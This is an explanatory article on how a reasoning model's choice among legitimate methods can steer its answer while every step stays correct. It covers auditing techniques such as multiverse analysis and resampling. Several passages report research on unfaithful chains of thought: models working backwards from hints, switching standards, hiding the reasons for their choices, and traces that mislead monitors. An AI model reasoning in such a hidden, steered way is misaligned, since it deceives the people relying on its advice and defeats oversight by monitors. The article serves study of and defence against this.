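# How a reasoning model's choice of method can decide its answer

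## How correct steps can lead to a chosen conclusion

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing, in a long chain of thought, before it answers. Many questions that people ask these models can be solved by several accepted methods, and those methods can give different answers. The model's choice of method can therefore determine its answer, even if every later step is correct.

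In an invented example, a manager approves a project if it is more likely than not to finish on time, and asks a model about the next one. Across the firm, 30 of the last 100 projects finished on time. The team that would do the work finished 12 of its last 20 on time. If the model starts from the firm's record, it puts the chance at 30% and advises against the project, but if it starts from the team's record, it puts the chance at 60% and advises approval.

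Either record is a defensible place to start. The firm's record covers five times as many projects, so chance distorts its rate less. The standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation in such a rate) is about 5 percentage points for the firm and about 11 for the team. The team's record, however, more closely matches the project in question. The two rates don't conflict. If the team's 20 projects are among the firm's 100, the other teams finished 18 of 80 on time, or 22.5%, which is consistent with both rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem, where a reference class is the group of past cases that supplies the rate.

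Suppose an auditor checks the answer line by line. The counts match the firm's files, and the division and the comparison with 50% are correct. A line like "let me look at how this team has done" decided the outcome, but it makes no claim that could be false. It decided the outcome only because the manager's threshold lies between the two rates. With a threshold of 70%, both records lead to rejection, so the choice of record changes the estimate but not the decision.

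### Splitting the problem and reading the question

A reference class is one kind of method. "Method" here means any overall way of answering a question, including how someone interprets the question and splits the problem into parts.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) describes two AI agents that analysed the same survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state. Their instructions gave them opposite prior beliefs. Both pooled all the countries in the survey and found essentially the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. One agent took this as evidence that immigration lowers support. The other attributed it to differences between countries and analysed the variation within each country instead.

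Many ways of splitting a problem lead to the same answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) contains a word problem about a school that sells adult and child tickets over two days, where a model can add up the revenue by day or by ticket type. If the two totals differ, one of the calculations contains a mistake, and finding it settles which total is right. The project example can't be settled this way because it contains no mistake.

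*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a model's reading of a question can shape its answer. A user asks a language model "Should we fear death?" and it replies that the fear is natural but ultimately not useful. This reply addresses whether fearing death is useful, but not whether death is bad for the person who dies, which might make fear appropriate even if it does little good. The user gets no sign that the model has replaced one question with the other. Ye and colleagues count framings, assumptions and values among the hidden decisions behind answers to open-ended questions. They compare these decisions to a data analyst's choices about outliers or adjustments, any of which can be reasonable and still change the result.

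### What a trace shows and leaves out

A trace is one complete chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm.

Ordinary language models write like this when a prompt tells them to, while reasoning models do it because of their training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this training mostly rewards the final answer and shapes the text before it only indirectly. A reward for correct answers gives a model no particular incentive to explain why it chose one method over another.

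Because people can read the reasoning text, developers use it for oversight. A monitor is a person or a model that reads traces to find unwanted behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews both the actions and the reasoning text of another. Outsiders often can't see the full text. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the oversight features that vendors document, reports that OpenAI returns only summaries of its models' reasoning and that several of Anthropic's models omit it by default. A summary can easily leave out the half-sentence in which a model chose one record over the other.

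Even a full trace may not show what produced the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that it does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a student who receives a note with the answer just before an exam. The student's explanation is faithful if it says the note was part of the reason for the answer, but may not be if it gives other reasoning and omits the note.

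According to Barez and colleagues, a faithful trace identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer. Their requirements include soundness, which means that the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logical correctness, and completeness, which means that the trace includes every critical cause of the conclusion. In the project example, a trace that calculates 60% from the team's record and recommends approval is sound. But it is incomplete if the model chose that record because an earlier message made it plain that the manager wanted the project, and the trace omits this.

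There is some reason to expect this gap. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs its chain of thought as working memory from tasks on which it merely tends to think aloud. Choosing which record to consult takes no long calculation, so a model can make the choice without writing down its reason, whereas it has to write out a long calculation that follows. The amount that models can do without text is also growing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models and can complete a much larger set of tasks without one.

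### The conditions for the effect

A choice of method can decide an answer without the reader being able to see why when the following hold together:

- Several legitimate methods exist. A method is legitimate if competent people in the field would accept it for the question before seeing its result.
- The legitimate methods give different answers. A question of this kind is method-sensitive.
- The trace gives no reason that favours the method the model used.

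The condition "before seeing its result" excludes a manager who decides that the team's record is the right one after learning that it gives 60%. It also makes legitimacy depend only on the field and the question, so someone can establish it without looking at the trace.

A reason given in the trace explains the choice of method only if it favours that method over its rivals. "Past performance is the best guide" supports both records equally, so it does not explain why the model chose one of them. "This team uses a planning system that nobody else in the firm has" favours the team's record. The manager can check that claim or disagree about how much it matters, and either way knows what the advice is based on.

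A model might use the team's record on half its runs and the firm's on the other half, for no reason connected with the manager or the project. Its answer would then be arbitrary but not biased. Steering occurs only if the choice of record also depends on an unstated influence that favours one answer. An unstated influence is anything that changes the model's answer but does not appear in the trace as a reason, such as a remark in the prompt about what the manager hopes to hear. Suppose (the numbers are again fictional) that the model uses the team's record on 80 of 100 runs when the prompt describes a keen manager, and on 20 of 100 when it describes a doubtful one. The manager's mood would then have moved the approval rate from 20% to 80%, even if none of the 200 traces contained an error.

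*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this influence can also act gradually, slightly shifting many small choices as the model reasons.

A model may also choose its method by fixed habit. If it always uses the narrowest available group, it would approve this project, but it would also reject one from a team that finishes 10% of its work on time. The habit affects the answers without favouring approval or rejection. Whether the model's picks are steered matters most to someone who relies on it repeatedly. Over fifty projects, arbitrary picks produce some wrong approvals and some wrong rejections, while steered picks err mostly in the direction of the influence.

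In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) used pairs of opposite questions and found something close to steering. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered No on 198 of 200 runs, and in the trace they reproduce, it compared hemispheres. The same comparison gives Yes when the two places are swapped, but the model still answered No on 126 of 200 runs, this time arguing that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each trace looks coherent by itself, so a reader needs both to see that the model changed its standard.

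This case does not quite meet the conditions, because the question has a right answer. The researchers had filtered out ambiguous questions, and few geographers would accept the model's second reading. A biased answer to a factual question usually comes with a false or inconsistent statement, which makes it fairly easy to catch. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that valid arguments hide similar biases on questions with several justifiable answers, but they leave testing this to future work.

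### False steps, wrong premises and invented justifications

Reasoning more often goes wrong in ways that a careful reader can catch, such as a false step or a wrong premise. Arcuschin and colleagues show Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaching the correct answer to a problem from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition, by summing a geometric series that diverges, with no hint in the trace that the technique is invalid. A mathematician who checks that line will find the error. Catching a wrong premise takes outside knowledge. In the separate experiment with pairs of opposite questions, models cited different release dates for the same film, which let them give the same answer to both questions. In the project example, a false step would be dividing 12 by 20 and getting 70%, and a wrong premise would be crediting the team with 15 on-time projects. A calculator would reveal the first error and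 the firm's files the second, but neither helps with the choice between the records.

Invented justification, in which the model already has its answer and writes steps to fit, is harder to tell apart from a steered choice. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that used spurious arithmetic to reach 4, and an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that needs no access to the model's internals. The experimenter cuts the trace short after each sentence and has the model answer from there. If the answer stops changing before the trace ends, the model probably reached its conclusion before writing the remaining steps.

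In a steered choice, the answer still depends on the later steps. If the team's record were 8 of 20 instead of 12 of 20, the same trace would end at 40% and a rejection. The steps do not explain why the model started from the team's record. However, the distinction between working backwards and working forwards is not sharp. A model that leans towards approval and uses the team's record because it expects a high figure is working backwards when it picks the method and forwards after that.

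A trace can also record the reasoning accurately and still be one-sided. Howe and Carroll (2025) make this distinction in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* when they define motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner works towards a desired outcome, for instance by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against. A perfectly faithful trace of such reasoning has the same imbalance. In the project example, the model may never have considered the firm's 30%. The trace would then include everything that went into the answer, but the manager would still learn about only one of the two records.

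A good reason in the trace doesn't rule this out either. In the analysis by Miao and colleagues, the agent that attributed the negative association to differences between countries had a reasonable argument. The same argument applied equally to the other agent's estimate, but that agent accepted its estimate without mentioning the argument.

Davies and Bearman note that biased reasoning in a trace can mislead a monitor even when the model makes no deliberate attempt to do so. In the manager's case, a monitor that looks for bad intentions or errors would find neither. To detect the bias, it would need the figure from the firm's record, which is not in the trace.

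### Why proofs are different

In mathematics, the choice of method has less influence on the conclusion. Two valid proofs from the same consistent axioms cannot contradict each other, whatever strategies they use. Exact calculations must also agree if they are done correctly. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a trace that begins with prime factoring and then switches to the Euclidean algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division. For 84 and 30, factoring gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 and 2 × 3 × 5, so the greatest common divisor is 2 × 3 = 6. The Euclidean algorithm also gives 6, because dividing 84 by 30 leaves 24, dividing 30 by 24 leaves 6, and 6 divides 24 exactly.

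The choice of method does affect whether the model reaches an answer at all. Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers with hundreds of digits can be infeasible by factoring, while the Euclidean algorithm remains quick. Research on strategies in mathematics therefore compares them by their chance of success. *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) shows a language model two plans for a problem, labels one as more likely to lead to a correct solution, and has the model judge, without using the final answer, whether that preference is reasonable. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) finds that how often a strategy appears in solutions does not reliably indicate whether a model can carry it out.

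The most influential choice is whether to try to prove a statement or refute it. Consider the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The claim is false, but it holds for every n from 0 to 39. A model that looks for a counterexample might try n = 41, where every term is a multiple of 41, and refute the claim in one line. A model that checks the first twenty cases and then looks for a proof will never find a valid one. If it runs out of time, it must still answer, and after twenty successes and an unfinished proof it is likely to say that the claim is probably true. Its early decision to look for a proof has shaped its answer, as the choice of record did for the manager.

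How a model interprets the question can also affect its answer, since it must interpret a statement before proving it. For example, every parallelogram is a trapezium if a trapezium is defined as a four-sided figure with at least one pair of parallel sides, but not if it must have exactly one pair. Textbooks use both definitions, and a short, valid proof follows from each.

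## Listing the legitimate methods and what each one answers

To find out whether the choice of method could have decided an answer, an auditor has to know what the other legitimate methods would have given. That takes four steps:

1. Write down the candidate methods before seeing any of their results, and note which question each one answers.
2. Strike out the methods that the context rules out.
3. Apply each of the remaining methods.
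4. Record the answer range, which is the distance between the highest and lowest answers.

The list has to come first because people tend to judge a method partly by whether they like its result. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) traces this concern in statistics to Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who argued that researchers who choose a test after seeing the data can get an invalid p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect) even if they run only one test. An auditor usually knows the model's answer already, so it helps if a colleague who hasn't seen it writes the list.

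In the project example, the manager might list five methods. One is the firm's record from before 2020, when the firm still counted a project as on time if it finished up to a month late. The manager strikes this out, because it measures a different outcome. The other four remain (the new figures are also invented):

| Method | Question it answers | Chance of finishing on time |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's record | How often does the firm finish on time? | 30% |
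| Firm's record for projects of similar size | How often does the firm finish a project like this on time? | 40% |
| Team's record, pulled towards the firm's | How often does this team finish on time, if 20 projects are too few to rely on alone? | 45% |
| Team's record | How often has this team finished on time? | 60% |

The 45% comes from adding 20 imaginary projects at the firm's rate to the team's real ones, which gives (12 + 6) out of 40.

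The answer range is 30 percentage points, from 30% to 60%. The manager's threshold of 50% lies inside it, so the choice of method could have decided the advice. It could not have done so if the threshold were 70%. How small the range needs to be therefore depends on how the answer will be used. A range of 4 points is harmless if the threshold is 20 points away, but not if the threshold falls inside it. If the answer isn't a number, the auditor can record which answers the methods give, or how often each method leads to a particular answer.

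### Methods that the context rules out

Two methods can look equally good until someone considers how the data arose. A standard example is Simpson's paradox, in which splitting the data into groups removes or reverses an association between two variables. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, give the counts from a study of 700 patients with kidney stones that compared open surgery (treatment A) with percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back.

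| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Treatment A has the higher success rate for both small and large stones, yet treatment B has the higher rate overall. The counts add up correctly (81 + 192 = 273 and 234 + 55 = 289). Each overall rate is an average of the two rates above it, weighted by the number of patients in each group. Large stones made up 75% of the cases for treatment A but 23% of those for treatment B, so A's overall rate is close to its rate for large stones, which are harder to treat.

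Suppose a reasoning model has to say which treatment works better, compares A's 78% success rate with B's 83%, and recommends B. The figures correctly show which group of patients did better, but a patient wants to know which treatment offers the better chance of success. Stone size is a confounder because it affects that chance and also affected which treatment the doctors chose. About three quarters of the patients with small stones had B, and about three quarters of those with large stones had A.

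A fair comparison gives both treatments the same mix of patients. *Causal Confirmation Measures* therefore weights each treatment's success rates by the share of all patients with each stone size, which is 51% small and 49% large. Treatment A then succeeds in 83.3% of cases and treatment B in 77.9%, nearly the reverse of the pooled figures. For the patient's question, the auditor can rule out the pooled comparison. A model that used it made a mistake, so the case no longer involves a choice between legitimate methods.

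Splitting the data by stone size needs a justification beyond the counts. If the same table instead grouped patients by how much inflammation they had a week after treatment, and the treatment affected inflammation, splitting the data would hide any benefit the treatment achieved by reducing inflammation. The pooled comparison would then be the better guide. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* recommends a test called the back-door criterion for deciding between pooled and split data. It allows a split by variables that the treatment doesn't affect, provided they account for every reason, other than the treatment's effect on the outcome, why the two might go together. Stone size meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on how the doctors chose treatments. If they also reserved one treatment for older patients, and age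 affects recovery, a fair comparison needs a split by age as well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a reversal cannot happen if both treatments go to the same mix of patients, or if one treatment's lowest group rate is higher than the other's highest. The kidney stone data don't meet the first condition, and they don't meet the second because A's lowest rate (73.0%) is below B's highest (86.7%). The entry cites simulations that put the chance of a reversal in a random table at no more than 3%, but it describes the figure's practical value as doubtful because researchers can group real data in many ways.

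Sometimes the pooled and split figures are both legitimate. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a larger share of known cases ended in death in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. "Where was COVID-19 deadlier?" could mean where a larger share of known cases ended in death, which the pooled figures answer, or where a patient of a given age was more likely to die, which the figures split by age answer. Both methods stay on the list unless the user's purpose settles the meaning.

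### When nothing breaks the tie

Causal knowledge settles the choice for the kidney stone patient, but it often cannot settle which reference class to use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this problem in 1949. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that each of the main interpretations of probability has its own version of the problem, including those that treat probabilities as frequencies or as degrees of belief.

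Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, replies that the reference class problem is not really a problem. On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which combines a choice of which features of the case to consider with a rule that turns those features into a number. Choosing a reference class settles only the features, so two people can both class a man as a consumptive Englishman aged 50 and still give him different chances of reaching 61 because they use different mortality tables.

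Höltgen calls a method calibrated on a set of events if its predictions for those events add up to the number that happen. Different methods can be calibrated on different sets, so people can choose the method they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about.

Suppose again that the firm's 100 projects include the team's 20. The firm's 30% rate correctly predicts 30 on-time projects overall, but it predicts only 6 for the team, which finished 12 on time. Using 60% for the team and 22.5% for the other 80 projects predicts 12 + 18 = 30, which is correct for the team, the others and the whole firm. A manager who will make many decisions about this team therefore has a reason to prefer the team's record.

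That reason depends on the assumption that past calibration will continue, which is harder to support with a short record. Höltgen proves that if someone draws d cases from a larger population, the average calibration error in the sample exceeds the population's by ε or more in at most exp(−dε²/2) of the possible samples, and the same limit applies to samples whose error is lower by ε or more. A method with a true average error of 0.2 would therefore show an error below 0.05 in at most 0.4% of samples of 500. For samples of 20, the limit is 80%, which guarantees almost nothing, although the true proportion is usually much lower. The result also assumes that the past cases are a fair sample of the future ones.

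The reply is weakest for single decisions. Höltgen accepts that someone who makes only a few grave choices, such as choosing a cancer treatment, can't expect calibration over so few, and suggests that people should judge general policies instead of single acts. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once reduces the problem, and that statistical tools can minimise it in that setting but cannot solve it for an individual case.

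A manager deciding on one project should therefore keep both records on the list and report the whole range. A manager with many projects has to state which set of projects matters before looking at the rates, because otherwise whatever might have influenced the choice of record can influence the choice of set.

### Trying every combination of choices

An analysis path is the complete sequence of choices that turns a dataset into a reported result. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible options for each choice and run every combination. If they can keep or drop outliers, adjust for one of three sets of variables, and use one of two statistical models, there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 paths. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 paths.

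In a specification-curve analysis, researchers sort the results of all these paths from lowest to highest and mark which options produced each one. The ends of the curve give the answer range, and the marks show which choices matter. If all the high estimates come from paths that drop outliers, for example, how outliers are treated accounts for much of the range. The researchers can also compare the whole curve with the curves they would expect if there were no effect. From the same results, they can calculate an m-value, the probability that a legitimate path gives a result at least as extreme as the one reported.

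Both techniques normally start from options the researchers thought of in advance, so they can miss a choice nobody wrote down. Balaji and colleagues studied AI-agent analyses from an earlier team, which had extracted 1,120 of the agents' decisions and sorted them using a fixed list of 21 categories. A third of the decisions did not fit any category.

### Building the list from finished analyses

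ForkSCOPE works backwards from finished analyses instead of using a fixed list. Balaji and colleagues applied it to 204 analyses by AI agents and 19 by human teams, all of which used the same football data to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin.

A language model first divided each script into passages that made an analytic decision and passages that didn't, such as those that loaded files or drew charts. This produced 3,946 decisions. The model then gave the same label to decisions that did the same thing in different words, which reduced them to 777 options. Finally, it grouped rival options into 317 forks. One fork is how to handle players with no skin-tone rating, and its options are the different ways the analysts handled them.

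To tell whether two options are rivals, the model has to judge whether one competent analyst could use both in one script. If the analyst could, the options are not rivals and belong to different forks. For example, an analyst can adjust for a player's position and also drop players with no rating, but dropping those players and filling in their missing ratings are rivals because the analyst cannot do both for the same estimate. Repeat runs that the analyst declares as robustness checks don't count as using both. As a safeguard, a program puts any two options that appear together in two or more scripts into different forks.

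The test also works outside data analysis. The manager can start from the firm's rate or the team's, but not both, so these are alternatives. Adjusting for the project's size is a separate choice with its own options, because the manager can start from the team's rate and then make the adjustment.

Analysts largely agree at many forks. To find the forks where they disagree, Balaji and colleagues calculate an effective number of options by squaring the share of analyses that chose each option, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. An even split between two options gives 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. They call a fork pivotal if at least 25% of the analyses reach it and it has more than 1.5 effective options. Seventeen forks met both conditions. Analyses that never reach a fork count as a further option, so a fork can also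 be pivotal because analysts disagree about whether to take the step at all.

This number measures disagreement between analysts, but a fork they disagree on need not affect the result, and a rarely chosen option can matter more. Only 22 of the 223 analyses dropped a particular sensitive variable, for example, but that choice could still help explain why results differed. Balaji and colleagues therefore also tested a wider set of 36 forks. In the AI analyses, these predicted 29% of the variation in the yes-or-no conclusion on held-out data, compared with 26% for the 17 pivotal forks. For the size of the estimated effect, the figures were only 8% and 3%. Even these links may reflect other differences between the analyses, since nobody assigned the choices at random. An auditor who wants to know the range of answers still has to run the methods.

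Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. This figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues used Claude Sonnet instead of Claude Opus to compare the code with the text, and they have not established which model was more accurate. A decision missing from a report might also appear in the agent's chain of thought, which this comparison did not cover. Still, reports are a poor basis for the list, because the researchers could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones from the text alone.

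The frequently used forks in the map are stable. When the researchers rebuilt it from scratch, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached appeared again. The rarely used forks are less stable, and repeating the grouping step on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks in total. The map also records only what the analysts did. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced all the AI analyses, and it was sometimes instructed to maximise support for the hypothesis. An option can therefore be common without being legitimate, so people still have to remove illegitimate methods from the list.

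### Listing answers to open-ended questions

A question like "Should we fear death?" has no dataset or script to collect the options from. Ye and colleagues built a system that instead generates a conceptual multiverse, a tree of decisions with an answer at the end of each branch. In their simplified example, the first decision is how to approach the question. Someone who asks what death takes away may conclude that we should fear it, because it deprives us of everything we might have lived. If they start with the experience of facing death, they may conclude that death gives life its urgency and that people who fear it misunderstand it.

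One AI agent generates the tree, following guidance that the researchers developed with an expert in the field. A second agent checks it, and a third rewrites the parts that fail. The check for completeness matters most for an auditor's list. A language model sees the options at one decision and tries to suggest another. If it finds a plausible approach that is really missing, the decision fails, and the repair agent can add the option. The other five checks test whether:

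- each step has only one reasonable outcome
- each option tells the user everything that its step assumes
- the options differ from one another
- an option contradicts an earlier choice
- each question follows from the ones before it

Repairs can cause new failures. When the agent makes a vague step more precise, for instance, it may add assumptions the user didn't agree to. On test cases the researchers had set aside, the checks matched the experts' verdicts 91% of the time. However, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generates, checks and repairs the tree, so it could miss an approach it tends to overlook at all three stages. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking people from different schools of thought what the tree is missing.

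Ye and colleagues tested the system with 15 students, five in each of three fields. The philosophy students wrote a short essay after using ChatGPT and revised it after exploring the tree. One reversed their answer, one separated different readings of the question, two changed a definition or conclusion, and one only added open questions. Another five described how an AI assistant should answer a controversial request, such as how to cheat in an exam, and all five revised their descriptions. One of them estimated that the tree contained about 90% of the answers they would expect. The last five gathered material for poems. Four said they had learned something about poetry from the tree, and none of the five said so about ChatGPT.

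Everyone used the tree second, so some of the revisions may have come from the extra time spent thinking. The study also did not test whether the trees included every legitimate option. An auditor can use a tree to list the options, but it doesn't show which ones a model took when it answered the question by itself.

### Methods that are not equivalent

Adding methods does not always improve the list. According to Balaji and colleagues, the psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad object that most multiverse analyses include alternatives without justification. An uncurated list mixes methods that are not equivalent, and the analysis becomes what they call a "black hole". For example, if a multiverse analysis of the kidney stone data treated the pooled and split comparisons as equals, the evidence would appear divided between treatments A and B, even though only the split comparison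 answers the patient's question.

Tom Heyman and colleagues responded to this objection in 2025 with a procedure in which independent raters judge which methods are equivalent. Balaji and colleagues present ForkSCOPE as a way to automate such judgements, but it automates only part of them. It can establish that two pieces of code do the same thing or that they are rivals, but not whether one rival answers the question better. Its display helps people judge this fairly by hiding how each option would change the result.

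Adding a method to the list can only widen the range of answers or leave it unchanged, so it makes sense to include disputed methods at first. If all the answers still fall on the same side of the threshold, the choice between those methods cannot have decided the outcome, and the auditor doesn't have to settle which of them belong on the list.

If the range crosses the threshold, the methods on each side of it need a closer look. In the project example, only the team's record gives a figure above 50%. Suppose the manager's colleagues agree, before seeing the rates, that 20 projects are too few to use without adjustment. The range then shrinks to between 30% and 45%, and every remaining method leads to rejection. If the model had recommended approval from the team's unadjusted record, its mistake would be using a method the firm does not accept.

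## Finding where the model commits to a method

If the answer range crosses the threshold, the auditor needs to know where in the trace the model settled on its method. Any reason the model wrote for the choice should be nearby, and anything that influenced the choice must have come earlier.

The simplest picture of the choice has two stages. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, treat a trace as a strategy z followed by an answer y. For a question x, the probability that the model produces both is:

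π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability that the model picks strategy z for this question. The second is the probability that it reaches answer y after picking z. Suppose a model starts from the team's record on 80% of runs and recommends approval on 95% of those. On the other 20% it starts from the firm's record, and slips lead it to recommend approval on 5% of those. Overall, it recommends approval on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of runs. Without any slips the figure would be 80%, so the advice depends almost entirely on the first factor.

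Cheng and colleagues use the formula to explain the effects of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and rewards for good answers make it more likely to produce the text that led to them. They compared Qwen3-14B before and after this training on mathematics. Each version answered every one of 240 questions 16 times, and the average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. One programming problem was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given distance apart in a list. Before training, the model searched a sorted list in eight responses, compared every pair in six and sorted the positions by value in two. After training, it searched a sorted list in all 16.

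Repeated runs are less informative if the model uses the same method each time. An auditor who asks a question 16 times and gets 16 matching answers may have seen only one method.

The formula holds mathematically for any trace, because any joint probability can be split this way, but it is doubtful that the model picks z first. A model may start with one method and abandon it, or try two and compare them. It may also drop a method because of the result, so that the answer influences the choice of method. Cheng and colleagues labeled each response only by the method behind its final conclusion, so their counts can't show any of this. Their theory also divides answers into correct and incorrect ones, so it can't account for two valid strategies that properly lead to different answers.

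### Locating the commitment point by resampling

The commitment point is the place in a trace after which the model rarely changes its method. An auditor can look for it by resampling, which means cutting the trace at some sentence and letting the model continue many times from there. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use resampling to measure what they call the counterfactual importance of a sentence:

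1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and sample 100 continuations, each of which starts with a newly written sentence and runs to a final answer.
2. Sample another 100 continuations with the original sentence left in.
3. From the first set, drop the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare how the final answers are distributed in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all answers, where p is an answer's share without the sentence and q is its share with the sentence. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

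In the project example, suppose the model recommends approval in 59 of 100 continuations without the line "let me look at how this team has done", and in 96 of 100 with it. The divergence is 0.67. But 40 of the 100 continuations without the line began with another line that meant the same thing, and 38 of those 40 ended in approval. Only 21 of the other 60 did, or 35%. Step 3 keeps only these 60, which raises the divergence to 1.46. Without that step, the line would look less important than it is, because the model often writes something like it anyway.

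The next line of the trace, which divides 12 by 20, would score close to 0. The answer depends on that division, but the model will almost always do it in some form once it has turned to the team's record.

Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model working on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier step had the highest counterfactual importance, above calculations and recalled facts. An older technique, which cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately, ranks calculations highest. It detects the step at which the answer becomes available, whereas resampling detects the step that made the answer likely. An auditor should therefore look at planning and backtracking sentences first.

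The evidence comes mainly from one model and from problems with a single right answer. The measure also tracks answers, but an auditor needs to track methods to find the commitment point. An arithmetic slip can score highly without any change of method, and a switch between two methods that give the same answer scores 0. To fix this, the auditor can label the method in every continuation, using the list of legitimate methods, and record the share that keep the original trace's method. The commitment point is then the first place from which that share stays above some level, such as 90%.

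Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations at each sentence come to about 14,400 per trace. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, used fewer continuations. They cut each trace at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and sampled 16 continuations at each cut, for a total of 144. With 16 continuations, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so this method can detect only large jumps. An auditor can start with these coarse cuts and then resample at each sentence in the interval where the share jumps.

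All of this requires feeding a partial trace back into the model. That is possible with models whose weights anyone can download, but not with a service that returns only a summary of the reasoning. With such a service, the auditor can only rerun the whole question and count how often each method appears in the answers. This estimates π(z | x) but doesn't show where in the trace the model chose its method.

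### How much the opening settles

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, tested whether the start of a trace has an outsized effect. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", which can be a long passage. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 competition problems and dropped the problems that a model solved every time or never. For the rest, they had the model answer from the first step alone and compared that early answer with the final one. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 38 problems remained, and final accuracy was on average 40% lower when the early answer was wrong.

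That is a correlation, and a hard problem could cause both failures, but the gap persisted among problems of similar difficulty, at 43% for the hardest group and 33% for the easiest. For a more direct test, Liao and colleagues took a correct solution from the end of a trace, deleted the sentences that gave the answer away, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. The DeepSeek model finished with the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct text and 28.5% after the altered text. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

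The altered text was a nearly complete solution, and few real openings are that complete. On a benchmark that Liao and colleagues built from faulty first steps, eight models lost at most 11.4%. Still, a model can discover a wrong number by checking its work. If it has started from the team's record, which is a legitimate method, checking will reveal no error and so give it no reason to go back to the firm's record.

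### What drives the pick

Models may learn from training data to choose a method without a reason. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues point out in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) that worked solutions usually show the path that succeeded but not why the solver took it. They call a point where the solver has to choose between paths a "fork in the road", and built a task around one. In a short version of the task, n is 10 and two chains of definitions start from it. One adds 12 to get m, then 3 to get k and 4 to get h. The other adds 19 to get l, then 17 to get j and 2 to get x. The model is given each step as an equation and has to find x.

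A solver who starts from n can calculate either m or l next. Only l leads to x, and the values along that path are 29, 46 and 48. A solver who starts from x has no choice to make, because x depends on j, j on l, and l on n. These links form a star graph, in which several branches leave one central point. The problems in the experiment had two branches of ten steps each.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on 6,400 solved problems. The solutions came in three versions:

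- Forward solutions started at the centre and took the right branch without explanation.
- Reverse solutions worked back from the target, which removes the fork.
- Explained solutions ran forward, but first listed the variables that the target depends on and named the branch.

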